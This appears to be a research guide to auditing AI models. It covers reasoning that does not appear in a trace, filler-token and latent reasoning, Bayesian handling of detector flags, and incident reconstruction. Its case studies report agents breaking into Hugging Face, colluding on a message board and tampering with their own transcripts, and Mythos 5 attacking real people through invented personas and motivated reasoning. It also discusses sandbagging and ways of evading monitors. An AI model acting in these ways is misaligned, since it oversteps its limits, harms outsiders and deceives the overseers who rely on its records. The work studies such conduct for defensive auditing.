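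In the invented hotel test, the suspect hotel came first in 29 of 40 runs with the planted passage and 13 of 40 without it. If the passage never counts against the hotel, about 13 of those 29 first places, or 45%, would have happened anyway. Repeating the test 4,000 times would make that estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the passage caused the model's recommendation to a particular traveler who booked the hotel last month.

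Only someone with the model's weights and the original trace, such as the trusted third party described earlier, could reproduce that run's calculations.

### Computation between tokens

A model also does work that it never writes down, even in its hidden trace. To produce a token, it converts the text so far into one vector (a long list of numbers) per token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every vector using information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The final vector determines the probabilities for the next token. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) describes this as billions of computations collapsing into a single token.

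The customer doesn't receive any of the model's internal vectors. In an ordinary model, a token that answers a hard problem goes through the same layers as a comma, so it takes about the same time to generate. If the model works something out within those layers and answers immediately, the work adds no tokens and no noticeable delay.

A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing. A layer can use what lower layers worked out at earlier positions in the text, but only the written token returns to the bottom layer. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform therefore has to pass through written tokens. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how many consecutive steps fit between written tokens, as a proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing. *How concerned should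 we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) cites an estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, performs about 400 consecutive operations for each token.

### How hard a problem models can solve without writing

Recent models can solve hard math problems without writing out their working. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Security Institute published in December 2026, tested this ability. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The highest figure for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the study, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems were for people, not of how long the models took.

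The institute's first measurement, in September, found that Astra gets half the problems right at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol at 3.6 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The institute cautioned that the estimate might be too high because of contamination, which happens when a model has seen test problems in training.

Such estimates are also very uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested Astra on 37 sets of problems, on subjects from math to chess. It gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes and a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, so the test had too few hard problems to show where the model starts to fail. A curve fitted to the 31 sets with short answers put the figure at 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary sets of much longer problems, and assuming Astra would get every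 problem in them wrong, lowered the figure to about 19 minutes.

That assumption is reasonable, since Astra already failed many shorter problems, but the result depends on it. The result also depends on the success rate required. With the same imaginary problems included, the difficulty at which Astra would succeed 80% of the time was only about a minute and a half.

The scores on individual sets need no such assumptions:

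| Problems solved without written working | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC visual puzzles, first version | 28% | 92% |
| Competition math | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

Astra's usage data showed no hidden reasoning tokens. In the earlier date-formatting example, an auditor could find 6,000 surplus tokens spent on chess, but Astra can solve most chess puzzles of this kind without any reasoning tokens. However, the researchers had set these puzzles as the task, and working on one silently while answering a different question would probably be harder.

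Models seem to be getting better at unwritten reasoning mainly because they are improving in general. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is making models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when they are better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture also help. If so, the problem will grow as models improve, even if no one tries to build a model that reasons in secret.

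### Meaningless tokens

A model can also benefit from extra tokens that contain no reasoning at all. In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on synthetic problems and prevented them from reasoning in writing. In some runs, they placed a fixed sequence of meaningless tokens before the answer. The sequence was the same for every problem, so it couldn't contain any information about a particular one. These are some of the results:

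| Model | Arithmetic, without and with extra tokens | Multiplication, without and with extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic with the tokens, but the researchers couldn't insert them into its answers directly, which may have biased the result. GPT-5.5 got almost everything right with or without the tokens.

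One possible explanation for the gain from meaningless tokens is that each extra token gives the network another set of vectors to compute with, which are then available to later tokens. This allows more parallel computation, but not a longer chain of consecutive steps. It can't be the whole explanation, because in one experiment on the open model Qwen3-235B, the gain remained even when the meaningless tokens had no access to the question and so couldn't have helped the model work on it.

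A second experiment matters more for an auditor. Claude Opus 4.5 had to solve multiplication problems and also follow a concealed instruction, which applied only when the correct answer met a simple arithmetic condition. Meaningless tokens raised its success at following the instruction from 33.5% to 44.5%, and it did as well as before on the other multiplication problems. It did not improve significantly on two harder conditions. Qwen3-235B improved much more on the simple condition, but it became much worse at multiplication, which an auditor could notice.

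This shows that a model can do a little extra work toward a second goal without leaving any sign of it in its text, which is much simpler than pursuing a complicated plan. The tasks were synthetic, and Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that the effect would get past a monitor in a realistic case. They also tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B through further training, but found no lasting benefit from the extra tokens when they tested the model afterwards.

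Newer models may make better use of such tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that 100 of them raised Astra's score on competition math by 9.5 points and 500 raised it by 12.4, but 1,000 did no better than 500. The researchers supplied these tokens. If a model wrote them in its hidden trace, the provider would count and bill them like any others.

Someone with access to the model's internals would have a better chance of noticing such reasoning. On one task, Baherwani and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-235B's vectors at the meaningless tokens. These probes predicted the correct answer better than probes trained without such tokens, though the model may not have used the information in those vectors.

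### Vectors in place of written steps

A model normally turns its final vector into a token, then reads that token at the next step. This discards most of the vector's content, because a vector can contain thousands of numbers and a token carries only a few bits. In latent reasoning, the model skips this conversion and feeds the vector back in as the next input. It can then go through all its layers again without writing anything, and repeat this as often as its designers allow, so the limit on consecutive steps no longer applies.

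*Lapras* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to take six unwritten reasoning steps before answering questions about sensor data, such as heart recordings. These models generated 23.9 times fewer tokens than models that reasoned in writing, and their answers were more accurate.

The time saved would be slightly less than the token count suggests. At 80 tokens per second, a response of 239 tokens takes about 3 seconds. A latent version with 10 tokens and six unwritten steps would take about 0.2 seconds, making it 15 times faster, if each step took as long as a token. The six steps would take 75 milliseconds, too short for an auditor to notice over the internet. A thousand such steps would take more than 12 seconds, however, and would look like an unexplained delay if the provider didn't count them as tokens. Timing could give some warning of long latent reasoning, though a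 queue could cause the same delay.

The saving in *Lapras* is less impressive because written reasoning wasn't much use to these models. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 66.7% accuracy with no reasoning, 61.8% with written reasoning and 71.2% with latent reasoning. A commercial model that needs thousands of written tokens to solve a hard problem might not save as much by switching to latent reasoning.

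There is also some doubt about how much of the reasoning happens in the vectors. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that a simple linear formula could partly translate the vectors into the internal states that accompany written steps. They conclude that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of those steps. But these models evidently relied on their vectors far less than on written reasoning. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, and replacing them with vectors from a different problem changed 2.5%. Replacing written reasoning with that of another problem changed 95%.

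There is no public evidence that any leading commercial model replaces its written steps with vectors. The closest known case is GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that part of it is a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives Nanbeige4.2-3B as an example of a looped transformer. This small open model runs its 22 layers twice, so it behaves like a model with 44.

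Looping adds unwritten sequential computation behind each token, but Astra still writes a reasoning trace. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A customer probably couldn't detect the loops. If every token went through the same number of loops, each would take slightly longer, and the auditor's timing calibration would already include the extra time.

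Some researchers worry more about future developments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model whose loop count OpenAI could easily raise later. It isn't clear that raising it would be worthwhile. One experimental model, Huginn, averaged 32 loops in training and could run with 64, but the largest published looped model as of September 2026 used only two.

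### Whether long tasks still need written reasoning

There is good evidence that long, hard tasks still need written reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra programming work together with a secret math problem that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve, and told it to hide the solution from a monitor. Astra managed to solve such problems during the programming work, but a monitor that could see everything it wrote and did always detected this. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text.

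OpenAI chose problems it already knew required written reasoning, so the test doesn't cover easier ones. The monitor could also read traces that customers never see, though an outside auditor might still notice their length. With the standard deviation of 1,500 tokens from the earlier example, detecting 1,000 extra tokens takes about 35 runs with the suspected cause and 35 without it.

Astra's poor scores on sudoku and KenKen support the same conclusion, since such puzzles can take many dependent steps. Baherwani and colleagues likewise found that meaningless tokens produced small gains compared with written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that the AI Security Institute still considers monitoring useful when misconduct would require long reasoning. But the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are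 weakening.

The theoretical argument for written reasoning is weaker than it first appears. A fixed number of layers limits the number of consecutive steps, but Geoffrey Irving reports that the experts he consulted on the mathematics of such limits consider a limit of little use unless it is very low. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, tests on open models suggest that 1.3 times as many layers would double the difficulty of the problems a model can solve without writing. At that rate, doubling the layers would raise that difficulty about sixfold. The researchers aren't confident in the exact figure, and extra loops would probably help less than extra layers.

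Misconduct doesn't always take much reasoning. A model can rank a certain hotel first or choose a wrong answer on a test without a long calculation, and it may not need to write anything about why. OpenAI saw something similar when it instructed Astra to attack a decoy server. Astra wrote far less reasoning when it also knew that a monitor would read it, and some successful attacks at the highest effort settings consisted entirely of tool calls, with no written reasoning. A monitor that could see the tool calls caught every attack.

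## Turning test results into a probability

When a test flags a model's answers, the auditor still has to work out how likely it is that the model misbehaved. That depends on the accuracy of the test and on how likely the conduct was beforehand, which statisticians call the prior probability. Bayes' rule combines the two most simply in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

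odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Lin and colleagues found that C³, the test that compares answers to reworded questions, had 67% recall at a 5% false-positive rate. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 67% to 5%, or 13.4, and no flag has a ratio of 33% to 95%, or 0.35. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. A flag multiplies those odds by 13.4, giving 1.49, which is a probability of 1.49 / 2.49, or about 60%.

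| Before the test | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 60% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 93% | 26% |

The probability in the first row is only 12% because, at that prior, honest models outnumber sandbaggers 99 to 1. Of 10,000 models, 100 would be sandbagging. The test would flag 67 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 67 of the 562 flags would be correct. The prior must be above about 7% for a flag from this test to make sandbagging more likely than not.

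Nobody has good figures on how often commercial models sandbag, so the prior is partly a judgement. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), which deals with AI-written text in academic publishing, recommends reporting the prior, the evidence used, any missing evidence and the resulting probability. An auditor can also give the result for several priors, as the table does. The evidence that first aroused suspicion can count towards the prior or the test results, but not both.

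The probability that justifies action depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a rule for releasing a model. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L. When L is 20, the limit is a probability of about 4.8%. A model whose probability of being unsafe started at 10% and fell to 3.7% after the test didn't flag it could be released. When L is 100, the limit is about 1%, and the same model could not be released.

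### Two tests with the same weakness

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) states that the likelihood ratios from two such tests can be multiplied only if the results are conditionally independent. Among innocent models, a flag from one test must not make a flag from the other any more likely, and the same must hold among guilty ones. If this condition holds and both tests flag a model, the combined ratio is 13.4 × 13.4, or about 180, which raises a 1% prior to 64%.

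*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, which covers medical tests done in sequence, calls this a strong assumption. The review describes departures from it with the phi coefficient, φ, a correlation between the two results within each group. If each test flags a share p of a group, the share that both tests flag is

p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

With the same φ among innocent and guilty models, two flags have these effects:

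| φ | Innocent models flagged twice | Likelihood ratio of two flags | Probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 180 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 41 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 21 | 18% |
| 1 | 5% | 13.4 | 12% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 between the two tests removes about two thirds of what the second flag seemed to add. Such a correlation appears whenever the same harmless quirk triggers both tests.

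Token count and elapsed time are the clearest example, since both measure length. A model that spends extra tokens rechecking dates also takes longer, so an innocent response that looks too long by one measure will usually look too long by the other. Agreement between the two is good evidence that the provider's token count is accurate, but it adds almost no evidence of off-task work. A tool call unrelated to the dates would add a great deal.

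AI judges can share weaknesses too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models an outside firm whose auditing agent belongs to the same model family as the system under audit. For most kinds of fault, the firm would find and report only 8.9% of what the company's own audit had missed, but 90% for one kind. These figures are calculated from assumed catch rates, not measured, but they are a reason to be wary of relying on a second judge closely related to the first.

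### One flag among many tests

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may run many tests, and some will flag an innocent model by chance. In an invented example, the auditor tests for 20 possible hidden goals. The model has at most one of them, all are equally likely, and the tests err independently. One test comes back positive. The likelihood ratio for "the model has one of these goals" against "it has none" is the average over the 20 possibilities:

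(13.4 + 19 × 0.347) / 20 = 1.0

The flag is not evidence that the model has a hidden goal, because a model without one would also produce one flag in 20 tests, on average.

The result is still useful for deciding what to test next. If the prior probability that any of the 20 goals was present was 10%, each one started at 0.5%. The flagged goal is now at 6.7%, and the other 19 share the remaining 3.3%. A second flag on new requests would raise the flagged goal to about 49%, if the new requests don't share whatever might have caused a false alarm the first time. If an auditor left the 19 negative results out of the report, the first flag would appear to have a likelihood ratio of 13.4.

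### What a clean set of runs rules out

An auditor may find no flags in 300 independent runs. If each run has a probability q of producing a flag, the chance of this result is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when q is about 1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of flagged behavior is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies it to drug trials in which nobody had a bad reaction, and warns that such a trial doesn't show the drug to be harmless.

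The behavior could be more common than the flags. If the detector catches 67% of cases, the bound becomes 1% / 0.67, or about 1.5%.

This calculation assumes a detector with no false positives. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate should flag about 15 of 300 innocent runs. If it flagged none, the auditor should suspect that it wasn't working as published. When there are some flags, the auditor can estimate the true rate with a correction given in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

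true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For 21 flags in 300 runs, or 7%, this gives (7 − 5) / (67 − 5), or about 3.2%. Chance variation in the number of flags alone makes any true rate from zero to about 8% plausible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the detector is weak, because the denominator is then small. With 20% recall, the same 21 flags would give an estimate of 13%.

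A clean result puts no bound on the failure rate if the detector's recall is unknown. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automated quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, which by the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3%, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The check failed a conversation only if the chatbot stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, and it did not use the comments of the AI judge that read the transcripts. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check passed all 220. An auditor can avoid this mistake by first measuring the whole detector's recall on cases with planted faults.

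The runs also have to be independent. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of the pairings of a prompt with a model produced no failures in three attempts, while several prompts failed all three times. Ten runs of one prompt are therefore worth less than one run each of ten prompts. Kaur suggests a rough correction:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

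Here m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. If the 300 runs were 30 prompts sent ten times each, and ρ were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 158 independent runs. The two bounds would rise from 1% and 1.5% to about 1.9% and 2.8%.

Finally, the tested runs have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. A clean result on one kind of prompt doesn't limit how often the behavior could occur on another. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into their models appeared with users who held particular extreme views, so a model could show no sign of it in 300 runs with ordinary users and still show it in 70% of runs with users who hold those views.

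Clean results are also weak evidence about rare conduct. In Kaur's calculations, 520 clean runs give a likelihood ratio of 0.07 for a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For 0.1% against 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so the auditor learns very little. Lowering the 95% upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

### Why published error rates may not carry over

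All these figures hold only if the detector performs as well in the audit as it did in the laboratory. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested that assumption in November 2026 on a monitor that OpenAI formerly used to review the actions of AI agents. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that, with the same deployment scenario and tasks, the monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated the test cases.

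The variation in miss rates has little effect on how strong the evidence from a flag is. If the monitor's false-positive rate were 5%, the likelihood ratio of a flag would fall only from 20 to 15, but the ratio for the absence of a flag would rise from 0.002 to 0.24. With a 10% prior, the absence of a flag would leave a probability of 0.02% at the lowest miss rate and 2.6% at the highest. An auditor should therefore be most careful about using a published miss rate when clearing a model.

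A test on harder cases wouldn't establish the miss rate in real use, because nobody knows which cases resemble a real model's misconduct. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), the source of these figures, argues that applying a measured miss rate to real use requires a separate argument for why the test cases are informative, and that making a convincing one is an open problem.

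The 67% recall of C³ comes from tests on models that researchers had told or trained to sandbag, and a commercial model might sandbag differently. False-positive rates also vary between models, as the false admissions from ordinary Llama models showed. If C³ had 30% recall and a 15% false-positive rate on the model under audit, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of only 2 and would raise a 10% prior to 18% instead of 60%. Reporting both results would show how much the conclusion depends on figures from other models.

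A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Kaur points out that recall measured on a reference model then overstates how strong the evidence from a clean result is. If a model suspected a test in 90% of an auditor's 300 runs and always behaved well when it did, only 30 runs would be informative. If none of those 30 were flagged, the upper bound would be about 9.5% on the rate of flagged behavior and, at 67% recall, about 14% on the rate of the behavior itself. Requests that look like ordinary work should arouse less suspicion than a formal evaluation, but an auditor who can't read the reasoning can't directly check whether they do.

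### Wording a finding

Three grades describe the strength of most findings. The record is *consistent with* a suspicion if the suspected conduct could have produced it but an ordinary explanation fits about as well. It is *evidence for* the suspicion if it is clearly more probable when the suspicion is true than when it is false, and the auditor can say roughly by how much. A claim is *established* if the result has held up in repeated, controlled comparisons and the auditor has tested and ruled out the plausible alternatives.

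These sample findings mostly use figures from the earlier invented examples:

| Suspicion | Sample finding |
|---|---|
| Off-task work | The pesticide document added about 600 hidden tokens. This is consistent with off-task work, but a harmless document on the same subject added 550. |
| Sandbagging | A test with 67% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flagged the model's chemistry answers. This is evidence for sandbagging, and raises its probability from 10% to about 60% if those rates apply to this model. |
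| Injected goal | We established that the hidden passage makes the model rank the hotel first more often (29 of 40 runs with it, 13 of 40 without). We did not establish that it caused the original recommendation. |
| Trained-in goal | The model chose the company's product in 130 of 200 comparisons with randomly assigned names, and three unrelated models chose it in about 100. This is evidence for a trained-in goal, but a hidden instruction from the provider could have the same effect. |

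A grade applies to one exact claim, so the hotel finding needs two sentences. An outside auditor can establish that a passage changes a model's answers, but can rarely justify a grade above "evidence for" on a claim about what the model was trying to do.

A report of a clean result needs to state the number of runs and the upper limit on the rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false alarms among 20 components, reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, and notes that the result may not hold for kinds of component it didn't test. For 300 clean runs, the auditor could write: "We found no flagged behavior in 300 independent runs. At 67% recall, we are 95% confident that the behavior occurs in fewer than 1.5% of requests like these."

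## Reconstructing an incident and asking for better records

Most of the tests described so far estimate what a model tends to do, but after an incident the auditor has to explain what it did on one occasion. Suppose the AI agent in the hotel example, now deployed, has emailed a traveler's passport number to an address nobody recognizes. Running the agent again can help, but the best evidence is in existing logs, and some of it may soon be deleted.

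### The order of work

The auditor first copies the requests and responses, the tool logs, the mail server's records, and the hotel page as the agent read it. The copies should include the encrypted reasoning blocks, which the customer can't read but the provider can. The auditor also asks the provider to save its own copy of the trace and keep the model version runnable, because routine deletion or an update could remove either.

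Even a company with full access can overlook records at this stage. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into outside organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including one with a fourth incident. Staff noticed the missing runs only while assembling transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these, or 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

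Once the records are safe, the auditor puts them on one timeline, correcting for differences between the computers' clocks. Suppose the agent's server recorded fetching the hotel page at 14:03:05 and the mail server recorded the email at 14:03:07. If the agent's server clock was three seconds behind the mail server's, the email left before the agent had read the page, so the page can't have caused it. The auditor can estimate the offset from an event that both machines recorded, and should state how much error remains.

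The next job is to match tool calls to effects. Every email in the mail server's log should have a matching call in the agent's log, and every call should have a matching email. The mismatches are often more informative than the matches, as some of these rival explanations show:

| Explanation | What the auditor would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Planted text on the hotel page | Emails in reruns with the text, none without it |
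| An instruction left over from earlier in the session | Emails when the session resumes, none in a fresh copy of the visible text |
| A fault in the customer's own software | A different address in the tool call and in the email |
| Someone else using the mail password | An email with no matching tool call |
| An honest mistake | An address close to one the traveler supplied |

Auditors do better to write this list before rerunning anything, because once they have seen the results, they can easily make one explanation fit. The reruns then use the saved page and simulated tools. In the invented test described earlier, the agent sent such an email in 6 of 40 runs with the hidden passage and in none of the 40 runs without it.

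In the write-up, the auditor notes the evidence for each step. The mail log records that the email was sent. The reruns support the claim that the passage makes such emails more likely. The auditor infers that the passage caused this particular email, and the inference is strong if the agent never sends such emails without the passage. The auditor is only guessing that the agent mistook the passage for the traveler's own request, at least until someone reads the trace.

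The auditor can ask the model why it sent the email, but the reply is one more output to explain. In a new session, the model has only the log the auditor pasted in, so its answer is a guess from the same evidence the auditor has. In the original session, the model's earlier reasoning may still be in its context, but the reply is a new account of that reasoning, and the wording of the question can affect that account.

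### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a security benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave each other messages. They used it to look for ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer, and about 700 later joined the attack.

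METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of an incident of this kind. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning traces, many millions of tokens long. They could question OpenAI's researchers and ask for more data, but they could not run the internal prototype model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

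These records settled much of the sequence of events. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators reconstructed when each action happened and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. To check how complete the transcripts were, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the action that posted it. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. That estimate has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and it doesn't cover anything the agents did without posting a message.

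The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. The reasoning traces suggest that many had a different main motive. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and roughly 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't check the classifications closely, so the exact split is doubtful. But many agents had already decided that their task was impossible, so finding the solution was probably not their main motive.

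The traces also showed that agents often knew the attack was outside their task. In the 10 to 30 transcripts METR searched for this, no agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test. A search of the whole set found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, though no agent did. The agents' actions alone would not have shown that any had considered it.

Some of the records were false. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and they worked on ways to alter them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that the agents had tampered with. In one, the recorded output doesn't match the recorded command. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. METR argues that if agents had gone on to hide something important this way, it would also have found cases between these tests and serious concealment. This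 argument is reasonable, but the search relied on an AI classifier that had missed several cases the investigators knew about.

An auditor should compare an agent's log with a record the agent couldn't reach. METR could do this at one point. Hugging Face reported that it cut off access on July 13, and the transcripts also show the agents losing access then.

Other doubts come from the scale of the incident. The investigators couldn't read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One of its analyses overlooked a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident it would have caught them. These problems weaken one of the more reassuring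 results, that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans, because GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the search behind it.

METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or anything after July 13, when the agents went further into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. METR didn't see that report before publication, and the agreement didn't include checking its claims.

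### The UK institute's own incident

Two weeks later, on July 28, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access for a security challenge, and they were running without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

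The institute reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge with automated scans and expert readers. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

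Besides the transcripts, the institute had records from outside the agents' reach. Its network monitoring had raised the alarm, and GitHub, which hosts the project, could see what the agents had posted there. Together, these sources leave little doubt about what happened, but they didn't settle whether Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. The institute's first report described the evidence on this as mixed. Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

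Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took up that question for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Unlike METR, they could rerun the model. During long tasks, the testing software replaces a model's earlier work with a written summary so that the model can continue. The researchers produced such a summary from just before the malicious code went in, then made edited versions that added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. From each version, they either let the model continue, with simulated tools so that it could do no harm, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

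After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked as often as before. With 16 edits, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, though it should not have attacked in any. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

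An auditor who had only questioned Mythos 5 would have concluded that it knew it shouldn't attack and would stop. Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

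A second experiment also shows how much later answers can differ from a model's reasoning during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, then asked them what the test was for. In 45% of its answers, Mythos 5 said it was at least partly a test of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Its reasoning during the task had raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The question probably prompted most of the alignment answers. An auditor who treated them as a record of the earlier reasoning would have concluded that Mythos 5 suspected an alignment test in nearly half of the runs.

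### When the reasoning misleads

Traces are better evidence than later answers, but an investigator can't take them at face value either. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than any other model they compared. It often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was an AI. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

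The researchers call this motivated reasoning. If Mythos 5 were just careless, some of its errors should have gone the other way. It also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers counted errors in the models' answers to questions, but also found similar arguments in a preliminary look at Mythos 5's reasoning traces. They suspect the bias comes from training that rewards finishing the task, but acknowledge that they don't have enough information about Anthropic's training to test this.

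Such reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as the model. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 also reasoned that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic concluded a monitor it used to review transcripts would probably not have flagged the behavior, because the reasoning appeared to justify it. An investigator can reduce this risk by judging the actions before reading the trace, then checking each factual claim in the trace against the other records.

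Omissions from a trace are also hard to interpret. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the model may not have considered the harm, or it may have considered it without writing anything down.

### What is lost without the trace

The 100 simulated challenges show how much the traces add. Each model had a legitimate target and an opportunity to attack an unrelated software project. The middle column of this table needs only the record of actions, and the right-hand column comes from the models' reasoning:

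| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
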